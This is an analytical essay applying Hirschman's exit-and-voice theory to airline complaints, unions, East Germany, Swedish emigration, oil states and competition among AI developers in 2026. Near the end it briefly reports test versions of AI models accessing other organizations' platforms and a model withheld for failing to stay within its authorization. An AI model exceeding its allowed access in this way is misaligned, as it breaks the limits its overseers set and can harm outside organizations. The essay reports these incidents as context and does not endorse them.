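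The airlines favoured customers who were probably worth more to them. The working paper's estimates imply that the odds of a reply were 27 per cent higher than for other tweets when the airline ran between 30 and 50 per cent of the flights from the customer's city, and 19 per cent higher when it ran over half. Mentioning a frequent-flyer programme raised the odds by 29 per cent. The number of followers made no consistent difference, except for the top one per cent of users, so fear of bad publicity doesn't seem to be the main reason for answering.

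This supports the idea that firms answer the customers they most want to keep, though the airlines with over half the flights should have replied most and didn't. A reply is also a poor measure of the compensation in the model, because an apology that offers nothing counts as much as a refund. Miller also noted that airlines had encouraged passengers to use Twitter to rebook after a cancellation, instead of phoning or queueing. Some of the tweets may therefore have been ordinary requests for service, which an airline would answer whether or not it cared about complaints.

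### Telephone complaints as competition grew

Beard, Macher and Mayo found a similar pattern among telephone customers. Their 2015 study, presented earlier as *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, followed complaints about local telephone companies over time. According to Gans and colleagues, it found fewer complaints in more competitive markets, after allowing for perceived quality. Beard and colleagues had shown that in theory the relationship could go either way, so the study tested Hirschman's view that people complain less when they can easily leave.

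The telephone customers complained to the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, whereas the airline passengers mostly wrote to the airlines. A regulator can penalize a company even when its customers won't leave because their alternatives are poor. People may have complained more in concentrated telephone markets because they could complain to someone other than the company.

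Both studies count complaints, and Clark and colleagues warned against treating complaint counts as a measure of influence. Customers in a competitive market who complain less because they switch instead may be better off than customers who complain more. A dominant airline that answers its passengers politely may still charge them more than its rivals could.

### Whether complaints improve service

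Miller's main objection was that the airline study explains tweeted complaints but doesn't show whether they lead to fewer delays or any other improvement. Gans and colleagues accepted the point when they announced the paper on a blog, writing that they didn't know if voice "actually helps in terms of performance".

People whose first tweet to an airline got a reply were more likely to tweet to it again, as one would expect if they thought complaining had worked. But they might also have tweeted again because they had another bad flight. Regular passengers would both get more replies and have more occasions to complain.

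Research on workplaces comes closer to showing whether complaints help. Grittner and Johnson (2021) concluded in *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* that deterring workers from complaining makes workplaces less safe, which would mean that the complaints had been helping to keep them safe.

### Unions and quitting

The economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff applied Hirschman's framework to trade unions in *What Do Unions Do?* (1984). They argued that a union makes voice easier, so workers should quit less often where there is one. Unionized workers do quit less often than other workers on the same wages, and they stay in their jobs longer.

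Union members may quit less simply because unions organize people who would have stayed anyway. To account for this, Freeman used a statistical model that removes each worker's fixed tendency to quit by comparing how the same person behaves with and without a union. He found that most of the difference in quitting came from a change in workers' behaviour, not from unions attracting stable workers.

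This is better evidence than a simple comparison of union and non-union workers, but it can't isolate the effect of voice. A person who moves into a union job has usually changed employers too, and the new job may be better in ways that the wage doesn't show. Freeman attributed the lower quit rate to grievance procedures and arbitration, in which an outsider can overrule the manager. Unions can also strike. The lower quit rate may therefore reflect workers' power to force an employer to act, as well as their chance to be heard.

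### Worker representatives in Finland

*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers a voice with very little formal power. The law entitled employees of firms with at least 150 workers to be represented in management. Firms and workers could negotiate the form of representation. If they couldn't agree, the workers could fill a fifth of the seats on either a board or a management group, whichever the firm chose.

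In a 1992 survey, about 81 per cent of firms with 150 to 199 workers had introduced representation or planned to. Harju and colleagues estimate that around half of the firms in this group did so because of the law. The representatives most often joined the management team, where they could speak but almost never vote.

Harju and colleagues measured how the gap between firms above and below the 150-worker line in 1988 changed after the 1991 reform. This difference-in-differences design assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths without the reform, and they had done so before it.

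If Freeman and Medoff's explanation applied here, workers who gained a voice should have quit less. Job-to-job moves, the study's measure of quitting, fell by only 0.7 percentage points a year, a change small enough to be chance. Sick leave didn't change either, though workers rated their jobs slightly higher.

Dismissals and other involuntary departures into unemployment or out of the workforce fell by about 2 percentage points, or 14 per cent. Output per worker rose by about 7 per cent, although the plausible range is from under 1 per cent to about 13 per cent. Wages may have risen by around 2 per cent, and profit margins stayed the same.

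The fall in dismissals is the most relevant result for people with few alternatives. Finland was then in a deep recession, and unemployment rose from 3.5 to about 16.5 per cent. Workers with little hope of finding another job couldn't credibly threaten to quit, yet firms that had to listen to them dismissed fewer people. The recession may also explain why the reform had no clear effect on quitting, since few people leave a job voluntarily when other jobs are scarce.

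The most likely explanation is that the representatives improved the flow of information. Managers learned things from the shop floor that raised productivity, and workers learned enough about the firm's troubles to help find ways of avoiding layoffs. This fits Schoppa's view that voice works by giving an organization information it lacks. The explanation also depends on managers and workers sharing some interests, as they did here, since the firms became more productive and lost no profit. Finnish workers already had considerable power, because collective agreements covered about 95 per cent of them and nearly all large workplaces had shop stewards.

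Harju and colleagues cite field experiments in other settings that produced different results. In Indian garment factories and Chinese manufacturing, anonymous surveys and similar measures made workers more satisfied and less likely to quit. Harju and colleagues suggest that these workers may have had fewer ways to be heard beforehand. A new way to raise concerns probably matters most to people who previously had none.

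### From flights and jobs to AI

An AI developer's customers are in much the same position as airline passengers when they complain about an outage, or about a new model that does their work worse than the old one. Under the airline model, a developer has reason to respond to them if each customer is profitable and hard to replace. Neither condition is certain to hold. A developer that sells subscriptions below cost loses no current profit when a subscriber leaves, and one that has more demand than computing capacity can serve someone else instead. Concentration in the AI industry would make customers more valuable only if developers used it to earn more from each of them.

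The passengers, telephone customers and workers in these studies were nearly all trying to improve their own service or job. Someone who objects that a developer's models help a government to spy on strangers wants a concession that the developer can't make to one customer alone, as an airline can when it rebooks a passenger. The developer would have to give up the whole contract, while the customer who complained would get little or none of the benefit. In the relational model she wouldn't complain, because B would be smaller than C. Gans and colleagues acknowledge that some people complain for the sake of others, but their model doesn't explain why a firm would give way to them.

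The Finnish evidence has a similar limit when applied to employees of AI developers who campaign against what their employers build or who they sell it to. In 2020 Harju and colleagues surveyed 111 worker representatives about their influence. Between 25 and 40 per cent thought they could improve working conditions, staff wellbeing or cooperation with management. Fewer than 20 per cent thought they could affect wages, and fewer than 5 per cent strategic decisions about production, outsourcing or investment. Training a more dangerous model, or selling one to an army, is a strategic decision.

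## Historical studies of citizens who left or protested

Unlike airlines and employers, states can discourage exit by closing the border and voice by imprisoning people who complain. East Germany did both for 28 years. In 1989 its citizens began leaving and protesting at the same time, and about a year later the state no longer existed. Social scientists have since compared successive versions of Hirschman's theory with what happened there.

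### East Germany behind the Wall

Until August 1961 East Germans could leave by crossing from East to West Berlin, and more than two and a half million people moved to West Germany by that route and others. Clark and colleagues think the government built the Berlin Wall because it recognized how much it relied on its citizens to keep the economy going and to stay in power. In the terms of their model, the government couldn't reduce its dependence on them (L), so it took away their alternative (E).

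Few people protested over the next 28 years, and most foreign observers thought the government was stable and needed little popular support. The government still let some people leave. It stripped the singer Wolf Biermann, a well-known critic, of his citizenship in 1976 while he was on tour in the West. Less famous people had to apply for an exit visa, and applicants risked losing their jobs or university places.

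*How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, by the political scientists Michel, Miller and Peters, uses data from more than 20,000 pages of declassified applications to study how officials handled requests to leave. Active opposition made officials more likely to approve an application, but also more likely to punish the person for applying. Pensioners were more likely to be allowed to leave, and professionals were less likely. So the government seems to have kept the people whose work it needed and released those who cost it money or caused it trouble, as Hirschman suspected rulers would.

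Late in 1983 the government gave in to international pressure and relaxed its emigration rules, and another 65,200 people left. Recorded crime of every kind soon fell in counties that lost more people, relative to other counties. The fall probably meant some relief for the government, because people who wanted a visa often broke the law on purpose to show how troublesome they were. But officials also used emigration to get rid of ordinary criminals, which would lower recorded crime without reducing discontent.

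The relief was short-lived. Several years later, political crimes, mainly attempts to cross the border illegally, rose in the counties that had lost more people. Those who stayed had learned from the release of critics that acting like one could get them out, and many now had friends or relatives to join in the West.

### The border opens

In May 1989 Hungary began to dismantle the fence on its border with Austria. East Germans could travel to Hungary on holiday, so they could now cross to the West, at first illegally and from September with Hungarian permission. Others, including families, climbed into the grounds of the West German embassies in Prague and Warsaw and camped there, refusing to leave. They were protesting as well as emigrating. The sociologist Carol Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that exit is often the only collective action available to ordinary people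 in an authoritarian state.

In Leipzig, people had been gathering after Monday prayers at St Nicholas Church. Early in September some of them chanted "we want out", and others took up "we're staying here". Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, drew on his interviews with participants to explain the second slogan. Some had meant that they would stay although they didn't like it, while others were warning that the government would not get rid of them.

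The political scientist Susanne Lohmann counts thirteen consecutive Monday demonstrations, from 25 September to 18 December. The largest, on 6 November, drew more than 300,000 people. Three days later the government announced freer travel, crowds gathered at the crossings in Berlin, and the guards let them through. East Germany became part of West Germany on 3 October 1990.

Hirschman had argued in 1970 that easy exit weakens voice. Detlef Pollack, a sociologist who had observed the Leipzig protests firsthand, pointed out that the East German exodus and protests of 1989 contradicted this theory. Hirschman accepted that exit and voice had grown together that year. The departures encouraged people who wanted to leave to demand it in the street, and they alarmed people who wanted to stay and reform the country. Earlier emigrants had mostly left quietly, so their neighbours learned little from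 their departure, but in 1989 East Germans could watch trains full of refugees on West German television.

Hirschman also borrowed the phrase "voice in pursuit of exit" from the historian Rebecca Scott. She had used it for slaves in Cuba after 1880 who won their freedom by taking their masters to court under a new law instead of running away. It is a fairly good description of the Leipzig marchers who wanted to leave, and it shows why counting exit and voice as alternatives can mislead, since some people complain because they want to leave and can't.

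### What the East German case can decide

Clark and colleagues read the case as support for their model. People stayed silent while they were trapped, protested once they had a credible exit threat, and won concessions from a government that turned out to need them. The order of events fits the model, but Clark and colleagues chose the case as an illustration after it had happened, and the border was not the only thing that changed. Soviet tanks had crushed a workers' uprising in East Germany in 1953, when people could still leave through Berlin. By 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev was unwilling to send them again. A government that can call on a foreign army needs its own people less, so L may have risen in 1989 along with E, and a single country's history can't separate their effects.

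Schoppa's view that trapped people organize fits poorly in East Germany, where they mostly didn't for 28 years. It fits much better in Poland, where most people also could not emigrate freely and the trade union Solidarity had around ten million members by 1981. Evidently, people who cannot leave may stay silent or organize in large numbers. One difference is that Poland's best-known critics mostly had to stay, whereas East Germany could send its critics to West Germany, a rich neighbour that shared its language and gave them citizenship.

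In *Exit-Voice Dynamics in Collective Action* (2003), the sociologists Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compare emigration and protest across East German counties. Counties with more departures had more protest up to a point, but protest was weaker where departures were very heavy. Pfaff and Kim explain this with two opposing effects. Departures show those who stay that others are discontented too and that the government is losing control, but they also remove the friends and colleagues who would have marched together. The first effect is stronger when a moderate number leave, and the second when a great many do. Pfaff develops the argument at book length in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006), where he treats mass departure as a focal point around which protesters could coordinate.

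The county comparison can't fully rule out a common cause. A town with polluted air and empty shops would have had more emigrants and more protesters even if neither influenced the other. That would explain why emigration and protest rise together, but it's harder to see how it would explain the later fall.

Pfaff and Kim's curve doesn't really conflict with Schoppa's, though it looks like the reverse. In Schoppa's curve, organizations respond least when leaving is moderately easy. Every East German county faced the same border, so Pfaff and Kim measured how many people left, not how easy it was to leave. They also measured protest rather than the government's response. Their finding does support another part of Schoppa's argument, that protest depends on ties between people who stay.

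Repression may explain some of the pattern that others attribute to emigration. In *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, Steinert and Dworschak (2022) found that counties with more political prisoners began protesting significantly earlier, even after allowing for how many dissidents the secret police had under intensive surveillance. Köhler and colleagues wrote out six versions of Hirschman's theory for authoritarian states, derived 112 testable implications, and checked them against East German data from 1970 to 1989. None of the six versions fully explained what happened.

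### Swedish emigrants and the labour movement

Studies of East Germany have to use emigration as it happened, even if local politics influenced it. In *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, Karadja and Prawitz (2018) looked for emigration unrelated to local politics. They studied Sweden, where about 1.3 million people, equal to a quarter of the average population, emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mainly to the United States. They asked whether the places these emigrants left became more or less politically active.

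The study used frosts and distance to port to isolate the effect of emigration, because a simple comparison of places with many and few emigrants could not. Oppressive landlords might drive people abroad and also keep unions out, or better-informed workers might both emigrate more and organize more. Unusual frosts ruined harvests in the mid-1860s and set off the first great wave of emigration. Frost gave farmers a similar reason to leave wherever they lived, but the trip to the ship was cheaper for those near Gothenburg or Malmö, the two ports that handled more than 95 per cent of emigrants. Early emigrants then sent home prepaid tickets, on which up to half of later travellers sailed. Places that had both frost and a nearby port in the 1860s therefore kept losing more people for decades.

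The economists used this combination of frost and nearness to a port as an instrument, meaning a source of variation in emigration that should affect politics only through emigration. They controlled separately for frost and for distance to the port, since either could affect politics directly. The design fails if frost harmed the economy differently near the ports, for instance because farmers there could more easily buy food or find other work. The results changed little when the economists accounted for each place's access to towns and trading ports, and frosts outside the growing season had no effect on emigration or politics.

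The table gives their results for a municipality with 10 per cent more emigration. The estimates for membership, welfare spending and local government are scaled down from their figures for a doubling of emigration.

| Outcome | Effect of 10% more emigration |
|---|---|
| Share of people in unions or the Social Democratic Party, 1900–1920 | About 0.2 percentage points higher |
| Participation in the 1909 general strike | 0.32 points higher |
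| Turnout in national elections, 1911–1921 | 0.8 points higher |
| Left-wing vote in the same elections | 1.2 points higher |
| Welfare spending per person, 1919 | About 4% higher |
| Chance of adopting elected local government by 1919 | About 0.5 points higher |

Few Swedes belonged to these organizations, so a 2.3-point increase in membership would move a municipality from the average to the top tenth. The spending result is the most relevant to discipline, because it also appears in 1918, when rich residents could still cast up to 40 votes each in local elections. Wealthy voters seem to have made concessions to people who had little formal power over them.

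Karadja and Prawitz argue that emigration may have strengthened those who stayed, partly because they could leave too, though they could not rule out other explanations. Employers could sack, evict and blacklist union members, but workers with relatives in America had less to fear from this. In the company town of Ljusne, the main employer owned every building and banned political organizing. After a clash with the local Social Democratic club in 1906, he had its leaders dismissed, and more than a hundred workers left for America. Newspapers across the country covered their departure, which badly damaged his reputation. When the plant closed the next year, the company announced pensions for its older workers.

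This fits Clark and colleagues' claim that a credible exit threat gives voice its force. It fits Gehlbach's model less well, because in that model a better alternative reduces the incentive to organize, unless it also makes organizing less risky, as it did for blacklisted workers. Another explanation is that emigration made labour scarce, so employers needed their remaining workers more. That would raise L as well as E, and the study provides suggestive evidence that wages rose. It provides little evidence that emigrants sent American political ideas home, since free churches and temperance lodges, which had strong American links, gained no members.

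The result is disputed. After a journal published the study in 2019, the economist Per Pettersson-Lidbom objected that the data missed about 30 per cent of Swedish emigrants and that the instrument picked up other differences between places. Karadja and Prawitz replied in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom* (2020) that his own test contradicted his argument about missing emigrants, and that his extra controls removed most of the variation the method relies on. In a later comment, also titled *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2022), Pettersson-Lidbom added that the study ignored migration within Sweden and overstated its statistical certainty.

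The complaint about certainty is partly justified. The study covers about 2,400 municipalities, but the temperature records for the crucial years come from only 32 weather stations. Neighbouring municipalities therefore largely share the same frost history, and the study has far fewer independent observations than municipalities. It also finds an effect on left-wing voting in elections from 1998 to 2014, more than half as large as the original one. That could reflect a lasting political tradition, or the instrument could be capturing some permanent difference between places. The examples of the Ljusne workers and the unions that ran English classes for would-be emigrants make the direction of the effect believable, but the sizes in the table are much less certain.

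Not every wave of emigration has had the effects that Sweden's did. Karadja and Prawitz cite Anelli and Peri (2017), who found that emigration during the Great Recession hampered political change in Italy. The difference may be partly due to who left. Swedish emigrants were younger than the rest of the population but had a similar mix of occupations, so their departure did not remove one political camp.

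### Governments that live on oil

Swedish landowners worried about emigration because they needed labourers, and the government worried because it needed soldiers. A public commission reported in 1913 that the way to keep people in Sweden was to improve their conditions through political reforms. A ruler who can pay for the state without its people does not have to worry about them leaving.

Clark and colleagues begin with a government that needs taxes from people who can move or hide their wealth. In seventeenth-century England, economic power was shifting from great landowners, whose crops were easy to count, to wool producers, merchants and financiers, whose property was harder to count. The Crown couldn't just take what it needed from them, so it had to bargain. A stronger parliament made the Crown's promise to consult them more believable, since it might need them less later. On this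 view, representative government grows out of exit threats against a ruler who depends on the people making them. But only those who can make the threat benefit directly. Mexican governments between 1876 and 1929, for example, were responsive to owners of technically advanced industries and preyed on nearly everyone else.

Oil interrupts this bargaining because a government that earns its money from wells doesn't need to tax people, so it doesn't have to offer them anything in return. It can also keep taxes low and spend generously, which makes people less inclined to demand a say. This is one version of the political resource curse, the idea that income from natural resources helps authoritarian governments survive. In other versions, oil money helps them survive by paying for police and patronage, which would matter even if the government still needed taxes.

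The model has two testable implications. First, the share of a government's revenue that comes from oil should matter more than the amount. A state that earns $10 billion from oil and $90 billion from taxes still has to keep its taxpayers content, whereas one with the same oil revenue and $1 billion in taxes can largely ignore them. Second, oil should prevent new democracies from emerging but not necessarily destroy existing ones. Clark and colleagues give Norway, Canada, Britain and the United States as examples, since voters there already had institutions that controlled the government when the resource money arrived. Whether such institutions exist before the money arrives also matters for forecasts that AI revenue will free states from their citizens.

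The political scientist Michael Ross provided the best-known early evidence in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. The pattern also held outside the Middle East.

Comparisons between countries can't easily isolate the effect of oil. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many other ways, and Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo centred their challenge to the resource curse on this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found that countries generally did not become less democratic as their resource income grew. They also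 compared resource producers with resource-poor countries in the same region, to see whether the producers had fallen behind a democratic trend, and again found no general resource curse.

The second comparison is important because the theory predicts that oil keeps a country from becoming democratic when it otherwise would have, not that oil makes a dictatorship more dictatorial. A study that looks only for changes within that country would find no effect. Whether neighbouring countries show what would have happened without oil is a matter of judgement.

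*The Big Oil Change* (2014), by Jørgen Andersen and Ross, argued in reply that Haber and Menaldo had averaged over two different periods. Foreign companies took much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many producing states nationalized their industries and prices soared. Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil hindered transitions to democracy after that change but not before. This agrees with Clark and colleagues' model, in which oil matters only once the money reaches the government. However, the case for an oil curse then depends on a few recent decades, and on a division of the data that critics could say was chosen to fit the argument.

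Wiens, Poast and Clark tested the second implication in *The Political Resource Curse* (2014), with data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Greater dependence on resource revenue made autocracies less likely to become democratic and had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. One of the three helped to build the exit and voice model, so the test is not wholly independent of the theory. Dependence is the measure that best suits the theory, but it is also the most exposed to reverse causation. A repressive government that frightens away investors will have few other industries to tax, so its dependence on oil will rise even if it pumps no more than before. Repression can therefore cause dependence as well as result from it.

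## Measurements of the alternatives to the leading AI developers

Swedish emigrants could leave because America admitted them and they could afford the ticket. A customer who wants to leave an AI developer needs a rival that has a good enough model and will sell it to her, and she must gain at least as much as she loses by switching. If she objects to something the developer did, the rival must not be doing the same thing. Researchers have measured the quality of rival models fairly well, but the evidence on the other conditions is less complete and less encouraging.

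### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines more than 50 tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, led the index, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. The Decoder's news article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* treats these short leads as a sign of much fiercer competition.

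However, someone who wants to leave a company cares how often the leading company changes, not how often the leading model does. A later table from Epoch AI lists the developer and release date of each record-setting model. OpenAI overtook its own model in eight of the 17 changes, so the lead passed between companies only nine times. By the table's dates, OpenAI was ahead for about 80 per cent of the time between the release of Claude 3 Opus and that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Google DeepMind was the only other company to lead. The website Globaia, using Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies up to a more recent record, which would mean about three more since June.

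Some of these changes are too small to matter. Claude Fable 5 took the lead with a score of 162.5 against 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference well within the margin of error.

The number of companies close behind the leader is more useful to a dissatisfied customer. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six developers including OpenAI had a model within nine points of the top score in Epoch AI's table. A year later at least eight did, including Meta and three Chinese companies. Nine points is a little under eight months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

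In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist DeLong suggests that AI is no longer a winner-take-all market if the top model's lead over the others has shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent. Percentages of an ECI score don't mean much, because the scale has no natural zero. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The growing number of companies within a few points of the leader better supports his conclusion.

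Prices also suggest competition. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, a fifth less than the previous version. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write.) Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices. Identical prices could result from hard competition or from two sellers settling into following each other, so the cheaper models are stronger evidence. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was to cost half as much from December, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 had only just overtaken it on another composite index, from the firm Artificial Analysis.

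### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are an unusual alternative for customers because a developer can't switch off a copy that someone has downloaded. Epoch AI measured how far they lagged behind the leading models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the last date on which no model had been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was three months.

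The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one unless the closed one was better beyond reasonable statistical doubt. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score raises the average lag to six months.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July, scored 157.3 in Epoch AI's table. The best closed model had passed that score in early March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind on the stricter test. But the lag is always shortest on the day a new open-weight model comes out, so one release can't show that the average lag has fallen. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports longer lags on particular skills, of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September.

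These longer lags may be more accurate. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, which compared the two kinds of test, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch also can't score models that the leading companies have not released.

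An alternative that lags by six months can still be useful. A firm that was satisfied with last spring's best model can now get something about as good without depending on a closed developer. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. But a firm whose competitors all use the newest closed models has more to lose by switching, because it might lose business to them even if it finds the open-weight model adequate.

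### Who may buy the strongest models

The ECI ranks models regardless of who is allowed to buy them. In 2026, the US government and the developers restricted access to several of the strongest models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. According to the venture investor Tunguz, it soon became unavailable outside the United States for about three weeks, because a Commerce Department export order required checks on foreign nationals. It returned around 1 July, running only on computers in the United States and with a 10 per cent surcharge. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its newest model on 26 June to about 20 partners that the US government had approved. Epoch AI dates the model's release to 9 July.

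For a few days at the end of June, most customers in Paris could buy neither company's newest model. They would have lost little if they could still buy GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored within a point of Fable 5. But Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. A foreign customer who could choose among three American companies might therefore lose all three through one future decision by the US government.

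Other restrictions have lasted longer and mainly concern cybersecurity and biology. TecAdmin describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, at the same price, with fewer safeguards in these two fields. Most organizations must pass a verification programme to use it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November to a small group of vetted customers and plans to add other approved ones. OpenAI has a serious reason for the vetting. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many of the world's servers use. Such rules barely affect an ordinary business, but a small security firm that fails one company's vetting may also fail the other's, which would leave it without a good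 alternative.

A supplier can also leave its customer. Cursor makes a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several developers' models. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November, citing its experience of contract violations by Elon Musk's companies. Tunguz reports that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic, and that Anthropic increased Cursor's allocation the same day. Cursor was well protected because it already had other suppliers and one of them wanted more of its business. A company whose product relied only on OpenAI's models would have been in serious trouble.

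Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a few private companies are starting to decide who may work with the best AI. His example is an Anthropic policy that let the company quietly degrade a model's answers to users who appeared to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticized it. In Hirschman's terms, such secrecy weakens both exit and voice, because customers who don't know that quality has fallen have no reason to leave or complain.

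Some open-weight models now come with conditions as well. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, released a smaller version on permissive terms, but Tunguz reports that hosting companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai before offering the full model commercially. Small users can still run the full model themselves, but they can rent it from a large cloud company only if that company passes the review.

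Competition and restrictions on sales are both increasing, but they affect different customers. A firm that uses AI to draft contracts or answer customers has more good suppliers than it had in 2024. Foreign customers who need the newest model, and anyone whose work involves computer security, are less sure that anyone will sell it to them.

### Who owns the computers

A rival can't take on new customers without the computers to serve them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic probably had more than one million. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million, out of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. Compute therefore looks less concentrated than the record of ECI leads suggests.

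Ownership of computing hardware is much more concentrated. Epoch AI reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, up from around 60 per cent at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Anthropic rents mainly from Google and Amazon, and OpenAI from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A customer who leaves Google's models for Anthropic's therefore still pays Google indirectly. Chinese companies, which make most of the strongest open-weight models, own just over 5 per cent of the world's capacity, and their share has been falling.

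Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Rivals may therefore lack the capacity to serve a customer who wants to leave, so a shortage lowers both E and L in Clark and colleagues' model.

Market shares would show more directly how much customers matter to each developer, but comparable figures are hard to find. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion in August 2026 and said other revenue estimates had been inflated. Even reliable revenue figures wouldn't show how many customers a developer depends on, because a few large contracts could account for much of the total.

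### What it costs to switch

Consumers can easily cancel a monthly subscription, and the main chatbots let them download their past conversations. The download is mostly useful as a record. It doesn't make another company's assistant respond the way they are used to, and they may have to explain their work and preferences again.

Businesses have written instructions and software to suit particular models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes guidance that prompts written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and may need revising. TecAdmin warns that Fable 5.2 rejects some settings that older Claude models accepted, such as one that forces the model to use a particular tool. Code that relies on those settings will produce errors until someone rewrites it.

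These examples show that customers who stay with the same supplier also have to keep adapting. If a firm has to rewrite and retest its software for its current supplier's next model anyway, moving to a rival at that point takes less extra work than at other times. Using several suppliers at once, as Cursor does, reduces the extra work further because much of it is already done.

Many businesses don't choose which model they use. Salesforce has made Claude the default in its customer-management software and in Slack, its messaging service. Tunguz argues that software companies increasingly bundle one developer's models into their products without offering alternatives, so buyers have to negotiate for the right to switch. A firm that objects to Anthropic might then have to replace its customer database to stop using Anthropic's models.

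### An illustrative calculation

This example is invented, apart from the token prices. A business uses its supplier's best model for 10 billion tokens of input and 2 billion of output each month, at $8 and $40 per million. It pays $160,000 a month for work worth $400,000. A rival's best model would cost the same and do work worth $385,000. Switching to the rival would cost $300,000, or $25,000 a month spread over a year.

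The supplier then restricts its best model to approved customers, which don't include this business. The business switches to a weaker model from the same supplier, which does work worth $330,000 and, for simplicity, is assumed to cost the same. The rival's weaker model would do work worth $325,000. An open-weight model would do work worth $270,000 and cost $70,000 to run, plus $35,000 a month for the move.

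The table shows what the business would be left with each month, in thousands of dollars.

| Situation | Stay | Move to rival | Move to open-weight model | Gain from best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both developers sell it their best models | 240 | 200 | 165 | −40 |
| Its supplier restricts its best model | 170 | 200 | 165 | +30 |
| The rival restricts its best model too | 170 | 140 | 165 | −5 |
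| Both restrict, but a better open-weight model appears | 170 | 140 | 185 | +15 |

Before the restriction, the business would lose by leaving. Afterwards it could recover $30,000 of the $70,000 a month it has lost by leaving, so E rises from below zero to about 0.43. A restriction by one company alone therefore gives its customers a credible threat to leave. If the rival imposes the same restriction, the threat disappears. It returns when an open-weight model appears whose work is worth $20,000 more, though the business would still be $55,000 a month worse off than it was at the start.

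Even a credible threat to leave may not lift the restriction. A developer that is obeying a government order, or that fears misuse of its model, won't change its mind to keep a customer who pays $160,000 a month. It might instead offer a discount of more than $30,000, which would be enough to make the business stay.

The result also depends heavily on how long the business expects to use the new supplier. If it spreads the cost of moving over five months instead of twelve, moving to the rival leaves it with $165,000, which is less than it would have by staying. Frequent changes in the lead could therefore discourage switching, because a firm that expects its supplier to catch up soon may prefer to wait. If the business's software already worked with both suppliers, it would pay nothing to move and would gain $55,000 a month.

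### Whether rivals behave any better

All these measures concern whether a customer can get a comparable product elsewhere. They don't show whether she can escape the conduct she objects to by switching, or whether all AI developers share the same fault, as Hirschman's carmakers did.

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported security incidents in which test versions of their models had accessed other organizations' online platforms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A customer who switched from one to the other over these incidents would still be relying on a developer that had reported the same problem. Switching to a company that has reported no incidents might not help either, since that company may have looked less carefully or disclosed less. If customers leave developers that report incidents, they also give every developer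 a reason not to report them.

The companies may still differ in how they respond. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization. It also briefly paused training its most capable models, then resumed after cutting off their internet access. A customer could reasonably prefer a developer that takes such steps, but she would need to know what its rivals had done in similar circumstances, which outsiders can rarely check.

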